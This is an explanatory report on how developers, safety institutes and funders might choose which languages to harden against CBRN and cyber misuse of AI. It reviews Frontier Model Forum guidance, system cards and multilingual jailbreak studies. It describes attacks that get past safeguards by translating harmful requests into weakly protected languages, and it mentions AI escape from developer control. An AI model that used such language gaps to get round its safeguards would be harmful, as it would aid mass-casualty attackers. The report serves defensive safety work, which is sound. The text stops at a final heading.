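# Choosing which languages to harden first against catastrophic misuse of AI

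## What it means to harden a language, and why someone has to choose

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions in dozens of languages. Their developers add safeguards to stop them from helping with serious crimes, but these generally work better in English than in other languages. Hardening a language means improving a model's safeguards, and the tests of them, for requests and answers in that language. The work needs native speakers, test material and people who know what a dangerous answer looks like, and nobody can do it for every language. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that people speak more than 7,000 languages and that most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of them.

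A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to pick which languages to harden first, as does a government institute that tests models or a foundation that funds safety research. For most harms, the goal is to protect as many people as the money allows. But a few harms are so severe that one success by one attacker outweighs a great deal of ordinary protection, and the best languages to harden against those harms may not be the ones that protect the most people.

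### Catastrophic misuse and everyday harm

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to help cause mass harm, chiefly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or major cyberattacks. The threshold for "mass" harm is a convention. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, used attack scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, that harm must come from a single incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the conduct covered as expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, cyberattacks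 and certain other crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The cyber clause is narrower than catastrophic misuse, because a person who directs a model through an attack step by step is arguably overseeing it.

Everyday harm to users differs from catastrophic misuse in who is at risk. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, found that researchers on multilingual safety discuss toxicity (insults, slurs, hateful stereotypes) more than any other concern. Users can also be harmed by bad advice. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Inuwa-Dutse, who showed that an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, recommended toxic local products as though they were safe to people writing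 in Hausa, a major West African language. Such advice endangers the person who asks for it, so the harm grows with the number of Hausa speakers who ask. In catastrophic misuse, the user is the attacker, and the victims may never have used a chatbot and need not share a language with the attacker.

Failure rates also matter differently for everyday harms and catastrophic misuse. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests in some language. That removes nearly all of the harm from insults or bad medical advice, but one success may be enough for someone planning a catastrophic attack. An attacker who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance, gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This figure is only an illustration because real attempts are not independent. The developer may ban the account after the fifth attempt, and a wording that works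 once will probably work again. Still, a 99% block rate that would be very good for toxicity gives little reassurance against catastrophic misuse.

A model can also answer a harmful request without helping the attacker. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could achieve without it, and Gupta and colleagues measure it against public tools such as a search engine. They recruited people with a little scientific training and split them into three groups: one planned an attack without the model, one used it from the start, and one planned without it and then revised the plan with its help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some model-assisted plans scored as well as an expert's for instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift in only one of the four domains, the radiological. So a model that complies with a harmful request in some language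 may leave the attacker no better off than a library would, and a ranking that counts only refusals will overstate the danger in some languages. SB 53 similarly excludes risks from information that is already public.

### The safeguard layers, and where language enters

OpenAI says it prepared GPT-6 Astra for release with several layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline work to detect and disrupt people who misuse it.

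Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers show the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it declines similar requests. The examples have to be in some language, and most public ones are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively English.

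A model can handle a language better than its safeguards do, mainly because the two come from different training data. The model learns languages from a huge amount of web text, which contains scraps of many languages whether or not the developer wanted them. Safety training comes afterwards and uses a much smaller, hand-picked set of examples in a few languages. A model may thus become competent in Swahili as a by-product, but it will reliably refuse harmful requests in Swahili only if someone trains it to or if its English safety training carries over.

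Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and it is weak for refusals. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) notes that training a model to be less toxic or less biased transfers well across languages while refusal training does not, and lists the reason among the field's open questions. One clue comes from Liang and colleagues (2026), summarised in a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, who found that a small subset of a model's weights accounts for most of its safety behaviour. Liang and colleagues lowered the success rate of attacks in low-resource languages, without retraining the model, by mapping its internal representations of harmful requests in those languages onto the region that triggers refusal. If that holds up beyond the eight languages and two model families they tested, the ability to refuse is already present, but requests in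 poorly covered languages fail to trigger it. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in the same review, also found that teaching an already safe model a new language can weaken its safeguards even when all the new training text is harmless.

An attacker can gain only so much from this, because models also follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. A language the model barely handles therefore offers little. The worrying languages are those in between, where the model works well enough to be useful to an attacker but its safeguards are too weak to detect the misuse.

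The next layer consists of classifiers, separate programs that screen the user's request, the model's answer or both. A classifier has its own training data and so its own language gaps. Krasnodębska and colleagues point out that developers train safeguard models such as Meta's Llama Guard mostly on English text reflecting Western norms. Shan and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for Southeast Asian languages, and Lemofouet and colleagues report that it raised the rate of successful defence by 48% over Llama Guard. Shan's team trained it on their own benchmark, which may inflate the figure, but some improvement is to be expected. OpenAI has also added classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Such a classifier might depend less on the language of the request, provided the model represents the same request in much the same way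 in every language. Given the trouble with refusals, that should be tested language by language.

Account monitoring is probably the layer where language matters least. Investigators can act on how much an account is used, on links between accounts, or on a pattern that builds up over weeks without reading Swahili, though they need to read it or have a decent machine translation to judge what a conversation was about. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can be made stricter for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A flag raised by someone's English conversations would presumably follow them into other languages, so monitoring could give some protection in languages that no one has hardened, with little extra work. It would not help against an attacker who opens a new account and starts in a language that nobody is monitoring.

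The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that when a safeguard fails outside English, it is often unclear whether the model, the classifiers or both let the request through. Whoever funds the hardening needs to know which, because training the model on better refusal examples will not fix a classifier that misses harmful requests in that language.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text on which to train or test models. The usual measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training data. Several research groups call a language low-resource when it makes up less than 0.1% of the archive.

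The label does not depend on how many people speak the language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) gives the example of Swahili, which is among the three largest African languages by number of speakers, along with Amharic and Hausa, but still falls under the 0.1% line. The paper places Swahili in a middle tier because researchers have built more datasets for it than for Hausa. Two teams can therefore classify the same language differently if one counts web pages and the other counts datasets. The mismatch between speakers and resources is common. Tech Policy Press reports a Microsoft Research mapping in which many languages with millions of users appear in only one evaluation benchmark.

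In 2020, Joshi and colleagues devised a finer scale that sorts languages into six classes, from "Winners", which have abundant text and strong backing from industry and government, to "Left-Behinds", which have almost no digital presence. Krasnodębska and colleagues applied it to multilingual safety datasets and found that 89.7% included at least one Winner, while 7.7% included a Left-Behind.

Even those figures overstate the data available for poorly covered languages, because a dataset can list a language but contain little useful material in it. Onuoha and colleagues audited the Hausa, Swahili and French content of 20 datasets. Some text that its makers described as native-authored was machine-translated from English. One project put Hausa and Swahili through identical steps, but the Hausa material fell below the project's threshold for translation quality, while the Swahili material cleared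 it comfortably. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native-language material on self-harm or sexual content.

### A field built around English

Yong and colleagues made the best-known count of the imbalance. They collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, published from 2020 to 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. They discarded 28% as off-topic and recorded which languages each remaining paper studied.

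| Year | English only | Other languages, alone or in a mix | Share that looked beyond English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, and in absolute terms it is. English-only papers led by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the shares in the last column, calculated from their counts, changed little even as the field grew quickly. Roughly a quarter or less of the work covered languages other than English in every year but one, and the share in 2024 was close to that in 2023.

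In the survey, English appeared in nearly ten times as many papers as Chinese, the runner-up. Other languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many at once. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages and so had little room for findings about Afrikaans. The imbalance was greatest in work on alignment and on jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals), the two topics closest to misuse. The survey leaves out machine-learning conferences and unpublished work, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

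Developers did not do much better. Yong and colleagues looked at the leading models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Of the 24 with a published system report, 20 offered wide multilingual support, and only 5 reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The true number may be higher, since developers may do more than they report, but an outsider choosing languages has to work from what they disclose.

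Newer surveys count other things, so they don't update the comparison with English, though they suggest that multilingual work has kept growing. Krasnodębska and colleagues found 111 languages across the datasets in the 43 studies they reviewed, which run to June 2025, and only 11 of the studies proposed any remedy. Lemofouet and colleagues, in August 2026, screened about 1,500 papers and kept 50 as relevant. Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 of them safety benchmarks.

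Very little of that work concerns catastrophic misuse. The taxonomy of harms that Krasnodębska and colleagues compiled from the literature has no category for CBRN weapons. The closest category groups firearms and explosives with drugs, alcohol and tobacco. Even a language that this research covers well can therefore be almost untested for catastrophic misuse.

Average scores can also hide a model's weakest language. Yong and colleagues reworked published harmlessness scores for several older models in ten languages. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6 against 82.2 for Google's PaLM-2, but it scored 62.6 in its weakest language, while PaLM-2 scored 70.1 in its weakest. Someone worried about an attacker who looks for the weakest language would therefore pick PaLM-2, even though ChatGPT would be the better choice for the typical user.

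### Who chooses, and what each can buy

Developers have the most options because only they can change the model. They can pay for refusal examples in a new language, retrain a classifier, or hire investigators who read it. They also have to deal with the consequences of overdoing it, since stricter safeguards make the model refuse more harmless requests, mostly from ordinary speakers of the language.

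Government safety institutes mainly fund testing. They can bring in native speakers and run the same evaluation across several countries, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). In that joint exercise, automated results differed from those of human experts in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute that finds a weakness has to persuade the developer to fix it.

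Funders, such as foundations and research agencies, can pay for what developers and institutes both lack: datasets by native speakers, audits like the one by Onuoha and colleagues, and research into why refusals transfer so badly across languages. They cannot access the internals of a commercial model, and they cannot publish a CBRN test set as freely as one for hate speech, because the questions may be dangerous.

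All three need some ground for putting one language ahead of another, and there are four main candidates:

- Harden first the languages in which safeguards fail most easily, and in which the answers that get through are good enough to help an attacker.
- Harden first the languages that people with the intent to cause mass harm already use.
- Harden first the languages with the most speakers, since they account for the most users and the most requests.
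- Harden first the languages whose speakers now get the least protection, on the principle that safety should not depend on a person's mother tongue.

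## How developers and institutes choose languages now

The most direct published guidance on choosing languages is an issue brief that the Frontier Model Forum released on 7 July 2026, and all four grounds appear in it in some form. The Forum's founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the brief is roughly what the largest developers are willing to recommend to one another. It mainly covers evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and what it refuses) for CBRN and advanced cyber risks, and says less about safeguards.

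### The Forum's criteria

The Forum wants threat models to drive the choice. A threat model is a worked-out account of who might attack, with what aim and by what route. Within that, it asks evaluators to weigh:

- how many people speak the language;
- how much the language adds to the range of language families and scripts that the tests cover;
- whether it is a low-resource language;
- how much threat activity there is in the region;
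- how likely adversaries are to exploit weaker safeguards in it.

Anyone can look up a language's speaker numbers and resource status, at least roughly. Developers' abuse teams and intelligence agencies hold most of the information about adversaries, and the Forum does not suggest how an outside funder might get it.

Diversity is an awkward criterion because how much a language adds depends on which languages are already covered. Suppose a developer already covers Hindi. Urdu is so close in everyday speech that speakers of the two can usually understand each other, but it is written in a form of the Arabic script, while Hindi is written in Devanagari. Adding Urdu would bring a new script but very little new grammar, and if the developer already covered Arabic, it would hardly bring a new script either. Tamil would add both a script and a language family. A developer who takes diversity seriously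 therefore has to rescore the remaining languages after each pick, rather than score them all once and sort the scores.

The Forum does not explain why diversity should make a model safer. The most likely reason is a hope that protection spreads between related languages, so that covering one language well in each family also protects the others. Refusals transfer poorly between languages, so this needs testing before anyone relies on it.

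The Forum also asks evaluators to account for dialects, multiple scripts and people who mix languages, so "Arabic" on a list of covered languages could represent very different amounts of work. Tests written only in Modern Standard Arabic would miss the dialects that people speak at home. The Forum points out that some technical knowledge exists mainly in languages other than English, so English tests may understate what a model can tell an attacker. This is a reason to test languages with a large scientific literature, which are rarely low-resource languages.

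The Forum also notes that an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help in a country with weak controls on access to biological materials. A developer could reasonably give a language spoken there higher priority for that reason, even if nobody had seen a threat actor use it.

### Three tiers and an exception

The Forum suggests sorting languages into three coverage tiers, each with its own depth of testing and protection. High-priority languages would get "full capability". Developers would choose these by number of speakers, presence of risk actors, diversity of language family and script, and available resources. Additional languages would get "basic capability". Low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some targeted research funding.

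The Forum doesn't define these levels. Full capability presumably means that native speakers with the right technical background write and grade the tests, and basic capability may mean something like English tests that have been translated and checked. Two developers could therefore follow the brief and do very different amounts of work.

The criteria also differ between the general list and the top tier. The general list includes low-resource status, which presumably raises a language's priority because its safeguards are likely to be weak. For the top tier, the Forum considers resource availability, which most naturally favors well-resourced languages, since a language with plenty of test data and qualified testers is easier to cover in full. The top-tier criteria also omit the likelihood that adversaries will exploit weak coverage. Read literally, the tiers put a language such as Hausa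 in the bottom group largely because it has few resources, which is also why an attacker might choose it.

The Forum partly addresses this with an exception for adversarial testing, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. It says more languages should qualify for this testing, because attackers can exploit any language "even where ordinary usage is limited". In practice, this means keeping a short list of languages for full evaluations and a longer one for adversarial testing.

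The Forum does not say how many more languages developers should test. Read literally, "any language" means all 7,000. But an attacker gains little from using a model in a language it can barely write, so a developer could test every language in which the model answers harmless technical questions well enough to be useful. A few hundred such questions per language would be enough to determine this, and they pose none of the security problems of a CBRN test.

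### Weights, conflicts and a list of names

The brief contains no weights for the criteria, no procedure for resolving conflicts between them, and no list of languages for any tier. The weights matter a great deal. The table scores three hypothetical languages from 0 to 10 on three of the criteria and totals the scores under different weights.

| Language | Speakers | Threat activity | Weakness of safeguards | Total, equal weights | Total, speakers counted twice | Total, weakness counted twice |
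|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 | **23** | 15 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 3 | **16** | 21 | 19 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 13 | **21** |

Each language comes first under one of the three weightings, and the brief gives developers no basis for deciding which weighting to use. A developer could also resolve such conflicts without numbers, for instance by listing any language in which testers get useful answers about biological weapons, regardless of how many people speak it. The Forum offers no rule of that kind either.

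Developers have decent reasons not to publish their lists of languages. They have different users and models, and the Forum says that threat models should drive the choice, which is a reason not to use one list for everybody. Publishing a list of well-tested languages would also tell attackers which others to try. That worry seems overstated to the extent that attackers can easily find a weak language by trying several, while a funder or foreign institute that wants to fill the gaps has no equally easy way to find them. The Forum calls for common disclosure norms, under which developers would publish their methods, threat models and aggregate results but keep sensitive test items private. Developers could easily publish the names of languages under these norms.

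The Forum's standards for a good evaluation also limit the choice, because they make every added language expensive. Graders need native fluency as well as expertise in the weapon domain or in cyber. Developers have to measure uplift against a baseline in the same language, such as what a web search would turn up. If they use another model to grade answers, they have to check that grader separately in each language. Unvetted translators and machine-translation services can leak dangerous test items. American export-control rules may also restrict who is allowed to see those items, which can rule out the native speaker a developer most wants to hire. The tests need regular replacement, because questions end up in training data.

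Feasibility therefore also influences which languages are chosen, though nobody lists it as a criterion. People who know both virology and the language, and who can pass a security check, are easier to find for French than for Hausa, regardless of how strong the safeguards are in each language. The Forum sees government safety institutes as the natural partners for this work, partly because they can provide secure facilities. The institutes have already run a joint test in ten languages.

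### What developers disclose

The lists of languages that companies use can be found in system cards, the documents developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. Anthropic's single-turn tests of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, each with one request and one answer, covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6, and results differed very little between the seven languages. Almost all of the gap between the two models came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time.

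That is reassuring about those seven languages but is little evidence about others. All seven have tens of millions of speakers and a good deal of text online. Anthropic does not seem to have picked them by number of speakers alone, since the list includes Korean but not Spanish, which has several times as many speakers. The seven languages use six scripts, which suggests that diversity played a part. Commercial demand or concern about particular states could also explain the choice, and we can't tell from the list alone.

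Anthropic reports its results on the most dangerous subjects by topic. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the company says it treats the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones, and has released it with expanded biological safeguards. For cyber misuse, it temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on its classifiers' false alarms. It found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. The executive summary's passages on these safeguards do not name a language. A general claim of robustness is hard to use for ranking languages, because a margin that is wide in English could be narrow in Hindi.

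Language gaps in these safeguards could matter a lot for Anthropic's most capable models. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic explains that the two are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. If Fable's safeguards failed in some language, anyone writing in it might get something close to Mythos without applying. Testing the safeguards in each language would show whether this happens.

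OpenAI also arranges its cards by type of risk. The chapters on model safety and robustness in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headed sections on jailbreaks in single and longer conversations, malicious instructions hidden in other material, and users under 18, but none on languages. Those sections could still include figures for particular languages, but anyone comparing languages would have to search for them. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, sorts its capability tests by domain (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement) and by the level of danger they are meant to detect. It also has a section on biological and chemical threat modelling, which the Forum recommends as the starting point for choosing languages.

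In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported multilingual safety as a single figure, the change from the previous model on an automated check of its safety policies across several languages. Pooling the languages could hide poor results in one of them, and the change alone does not show either model's failure rate. The Forum has since recommended reporting results by language, dialect or script, and type of harm, and advised against a single aggregate score. Google handles CBRN and cyber risks separately, under its Frontier Safety Framework, so the multilingual figure does not show how well the safeguards against catastrophic misuse work outside English.

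### AILuminate and the New Delhi commitments

One advantage of shared benchmarks is that their makers publish which languages they cover. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs standard tests for AI, covers 12 kinds of harm in its AILuminate benchmark. One is indiscriminate weapons, including CBRN weapons, so AILuminate partly covers catastrophic misuse, but it measures whether answers break a safety standard, not uplift. It currently works in Chinese, English and French, and the Frontier Model Forum reports plans to add Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Malay and Tamil.

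| Language | Anthropic's single-turn tests, Claude Mythos Preview | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Tested | Covered |
| English | Tested | Covered |
| French | Tested | Covered |
| Hindi | Tested | Planned |
| Korean | Tested | Planned |
| Arabic | Tested | – |
| Russian | Tested | – |
| Japanese | – | Planned |
| Malay | – | Planned |
| Tamil | – | Planned |

Even with the planned additions, Anthropic's and AILuminate's lists cover only ten languages, five of which are on both. Neither list includes Spanish, Portuguese or any language of sub-Saharan Africa. The overlap may only reflect where test data and qualified testers already exist, rather than agreement about priorities. AILuminate's planned languages do broaden the coverage, because Tamil and Malay belong to language families that Anthropic's seven do not include.

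According to the Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, instead recognise the need to strengthen models' multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Choosing languages because they are under-represented is close to choosing them for fairness, and it would favour many languages that neither list in the table includes.

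The two halves of that commitment could conflict. Improving a model in a neglected language helps the people who speak it, but it also makes the model more useful to an attacker who writes in it. If a developer improves its model's Hausa this year and tests its Hausa safeguards two years later, it will have moved Hausa into the dangerous middle group, where the model works well and the safeguards do not. A developer that takes up both halves should at least test the safeguards before it releases the improvement.

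### Facebook's country tiers

The best-known precedent for what can happen under a tier system comes from social media. In October 2021 a group of news organisations reported on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed. Casey Newton wrote in *The Verge* that at the end of 2019 the company sorted the world's countries into tiers for extra protection around elections. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, "tier zero", and got "war rooms" where staff monitored the network continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy got most of the same help. Another 22 countries went without the war rooms. In the rest of the world, Facebook would review election-related material only if content moderators escalated it.

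Newton reported that Facebook's criteria were neither public nor open to outside review. The company said at the time that its wider work on at-risk countries considered the risk of offline violence, how much people there used its products, and current events such as elections. These factors resemble the Forum's criteria of threat activity and number of users, applied to countries.

Critics blamed Facebook's priorities for leaving dangerous places with little protection, and Haugen told the US Senate that the company's neglect was contributing to ethnic violence in Ethiopia. Elizabeth Culliford and Brad Heath reported for Reuters that in 2020 Facebook had no classifiers to detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages. Facebook replied that it had since added them and that its reviewers covered more than 70 languages. The documents are good evidence that the classifiers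 were missing, but much weaker evidence of how much violence better classifiers would have prevented, because Ethiopia was sliding into civil war for reasons that had little to do with Facebook.

India was in tier zero, Facebook's top tier, but that did not guarantee protection in the languages people used there. Sheera Frenkel and Davey Alba reported in the *New York Times* that Facebook had trained its AI systems on only five of India's 22 officially recognised languages and lacked enough data to police content adequately even in Hindi and Bengali. A developer that ranks regions by threat and assumes that their languages will then be covered could make the same mistake.

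Facebook's precedent is weaker in one respect, because the harm from giving a country little protection fell mostly on people there, while the victims of catastrophic misuse may not speak the attacker's language.

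## Ranking by how easily safeguards fail in each language

The most direct way to rank languages is to test them. Testers put the same harmful requests to a model in many languages, and the developer starts by hardening the languages in which the model answers the most requests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Newer results vary a great deal with the model, the kind of request and the way testers score the answers, so sorting languages by how little text they have online is not a reliable substitute for testing.

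### Low-resource languages are not always the weakest

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. They ran most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. From each configuration they collected ten answers to each request in each language, about 1.9 million in all. The requests came from MultiJail, a public test set covering crime, violence, discrimination and similar harms. In the original MultiJail study, which tested older models, requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource languages.

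With the newer models, safeguards failed most often in English for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Grok's bypass rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. For GPT models, the worst language was more often Swahili or Javanese, as the older research would predict. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only looked safer in other languages because it had not understood the question, and found signs of misunderstanding in 2.2% of its answers. They have no explanation for why some models fail more in English.

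When the exercise was repeated with XSafety, a test set that other researchers had built differently, English was again worst for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but not the same 22. Eight fewer Grok configurations showed the pattern, and eight GPT configurations now did. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of MultiJail. However, a model's weakest language can change with the test set, so a single benchmark is not a reliable basis for a ranking.

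Language also made little consistent difference for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used an automated attacker to try to lead three agents through illicit tasks over several turns, in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. The attacker could try up to ten plans per task. For each language, the study estimated a hazard ratio, which is the chance that the next plan succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, divided by the same chance in English. A ratio of 1.5 means that each new plan is about 50% more likely to work than in English.

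Thirteen of the 18 ratios were statistically indistinguishable from 1. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. At 95% confidence, about one of 18 comparisons should look significant by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain all five differences. But the differences don't follow how much text each language has online, since French has far more than Telugu. Qwen3-Next's results in Hindi and Telugu may also not reflect stronger safeguards, because it seems to have used its tools imperfectly in those languages and so failed to do what the attacker wanted.

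The evidence closest to catastrophic misuse comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Of its 1,235 tasks, 389 concern CBRN weapons or explosives. *ROK-FORTRESS* varies both the language of a request and its setting, to separate the effect of the language from the effect of a less familiar place. For example, a request that mentions an American facility appears in English and Korean, and so does a version that mentions a comparable Korean facility. Requests with no local references vary only in language.

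Each task came with a checklist of up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content in the answer, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. An answer's score is the total weight of the questions marked yes divided by the total weight of the checklist, and a refusal scores zero. If a checklist has weights of 1, 2, 3 and 3 and only the first and third questions are marked yes, the answer scores 4/9, or 44 out of 100.

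Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and by 7.9 points on the CBRN and explosives tasks. Replacing the American setting with a Korean one lowered the score by about 4 points. Every model except Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro did better in Korean on the tasks without local references.

Part of the drop probably comes from how the red-teamers wrote the requests. They had refined their wording in English, mostly against American models, and translation may have made it less effective. When Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak tactics and asked for the same things directly, the average difference between the languages shrank to about 1 point. The closed models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but all five open-weight models, which anyone can download, complied more often in Korean,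 by 6.0 points on average. This matters because whoever runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifiers and account monitoring, so that only the model's trained refusals remain as protection.

Two small open models behaved similarly in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026). Refusals of disguised requests rose in several languages, by 40 points for one model in Hindi, while direct requests often drew more harmful answers outside English. A translated jailbreak mainly tests how well an English trick survives translation, so safeguards that resist translated tricks in a language may still be weak against tricks devised in that language. Direct requests avoid this problem but are a poor stand-in for a skilled attacker.

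Much evidence still supports the older view that safeguards fail more often in low-resource languages. In *Minionese*, a benchmark of 18 languages, requests that models reliably refuse in English could still draw harmful answers in low-resource languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested 75 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. That rate is far below the 79% reported in 2023, but the 2023 figure counted a request as successful if it worked in any of several low-resource languages, so it overstates the rate for a typical single language.

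The safety institutes' ten-language joint test falls somewhere in between. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one open model's answers on average and 73.7% of another's. Other languages generally lagged slightly behind English, including well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, but all were within roughly 10 to 15 points of it. On privacy, however, English did about 8 points worse than the best other language for one model and 14 points worse for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories of harm. A language can therefore be badly protected in one model and reasonably well protected in another, so a ranking made for one developer may be wrong for the next.

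### What a bypass rate mixes together

A high bypass rate in Swahili could mean that one model's safety training does not reach Swahili, that all models struggle with Swahili, or that a few of the test requests went wrong in translation. Each problem needs a different repair. Zhang and colleagues separated them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that can distinguish a hard exam question from a weak student. Their formula for the probability that a model responds safely to a request in a given language is:

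P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The terms in the first inner bracket describe the model, and those in the second describe the difficulty of the request:

- θ (theta) is how reliably the model refuses harmful requests overall.
- δ (delta) is how much better or worse that particular model does in this language.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is how much harder the language makes requests in general, for every model.
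- τ (tau) is how much harder this one request is in this language, beyond what γ already covers.
- α (alpha) is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and 3 into 95%.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. With invented values of θ = 1.5, β = 0 and α = 2, the probability of a safe response is σ(3), or 95%, so the model fails 5% of the time. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the bracket falls from 1.5 to 1.0 and the model fails 12% of the time. If one request also has a τ of 0.5 in Swahili, the bracket falls to 0.5 and the model fails on that request 27% of the time. A simple comparison of rates would show the increase from 5% to 27%, but not that most of it comes from τ, which is specific to that request.

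A developer who finds a strongly negative δ has a reason to add refusal training in that language. A high γ applies to every model, so it is a better guide for a funder deciding where to pay for shared datasets. A high τ is a reason to check the request itself, starting with its translation.

The data alone don't determine how much of a gap belongs to γ and how much to τ, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from τ for every request would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages, assumed that τ was close to zero for those, and measured the others against them. In simulations, this worked well when some requests became harder in translation and others easier. It failed when half of the requests became harder and none became easier, because about 60% of the 40 chosen requests were then among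 those that had become harder. The overall gap for a language is thus more trustworthy than its split between γ and τ.

Zhang and colleagues counted the requests that were harder to handle safely in each language than in English, even after accounting for the language's overall difference from English. These made up 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, against 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The most extreme cases were more common for physical subjects, such as theft and weapons, than for abstract ones, such as discrimination. A model can therefore be safer on average in Javanese than in English and still have more isolated failures in Javanese, and a single failure may be enough for catastrophic misuse.

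The formula is less helpful for languages that nobody has tested. When the team left one language out and predicted its results from the others, the predictions were good, scoring 0.875 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. But the formula had no data on the missing language, so the accuracy must come mostly from knowing which models are weak and which requests are hard. The score doesn't show whether the missing language is weaker than its neighbours, so a developer still has to test the language to find out.

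### Errors large enough to reorder the list

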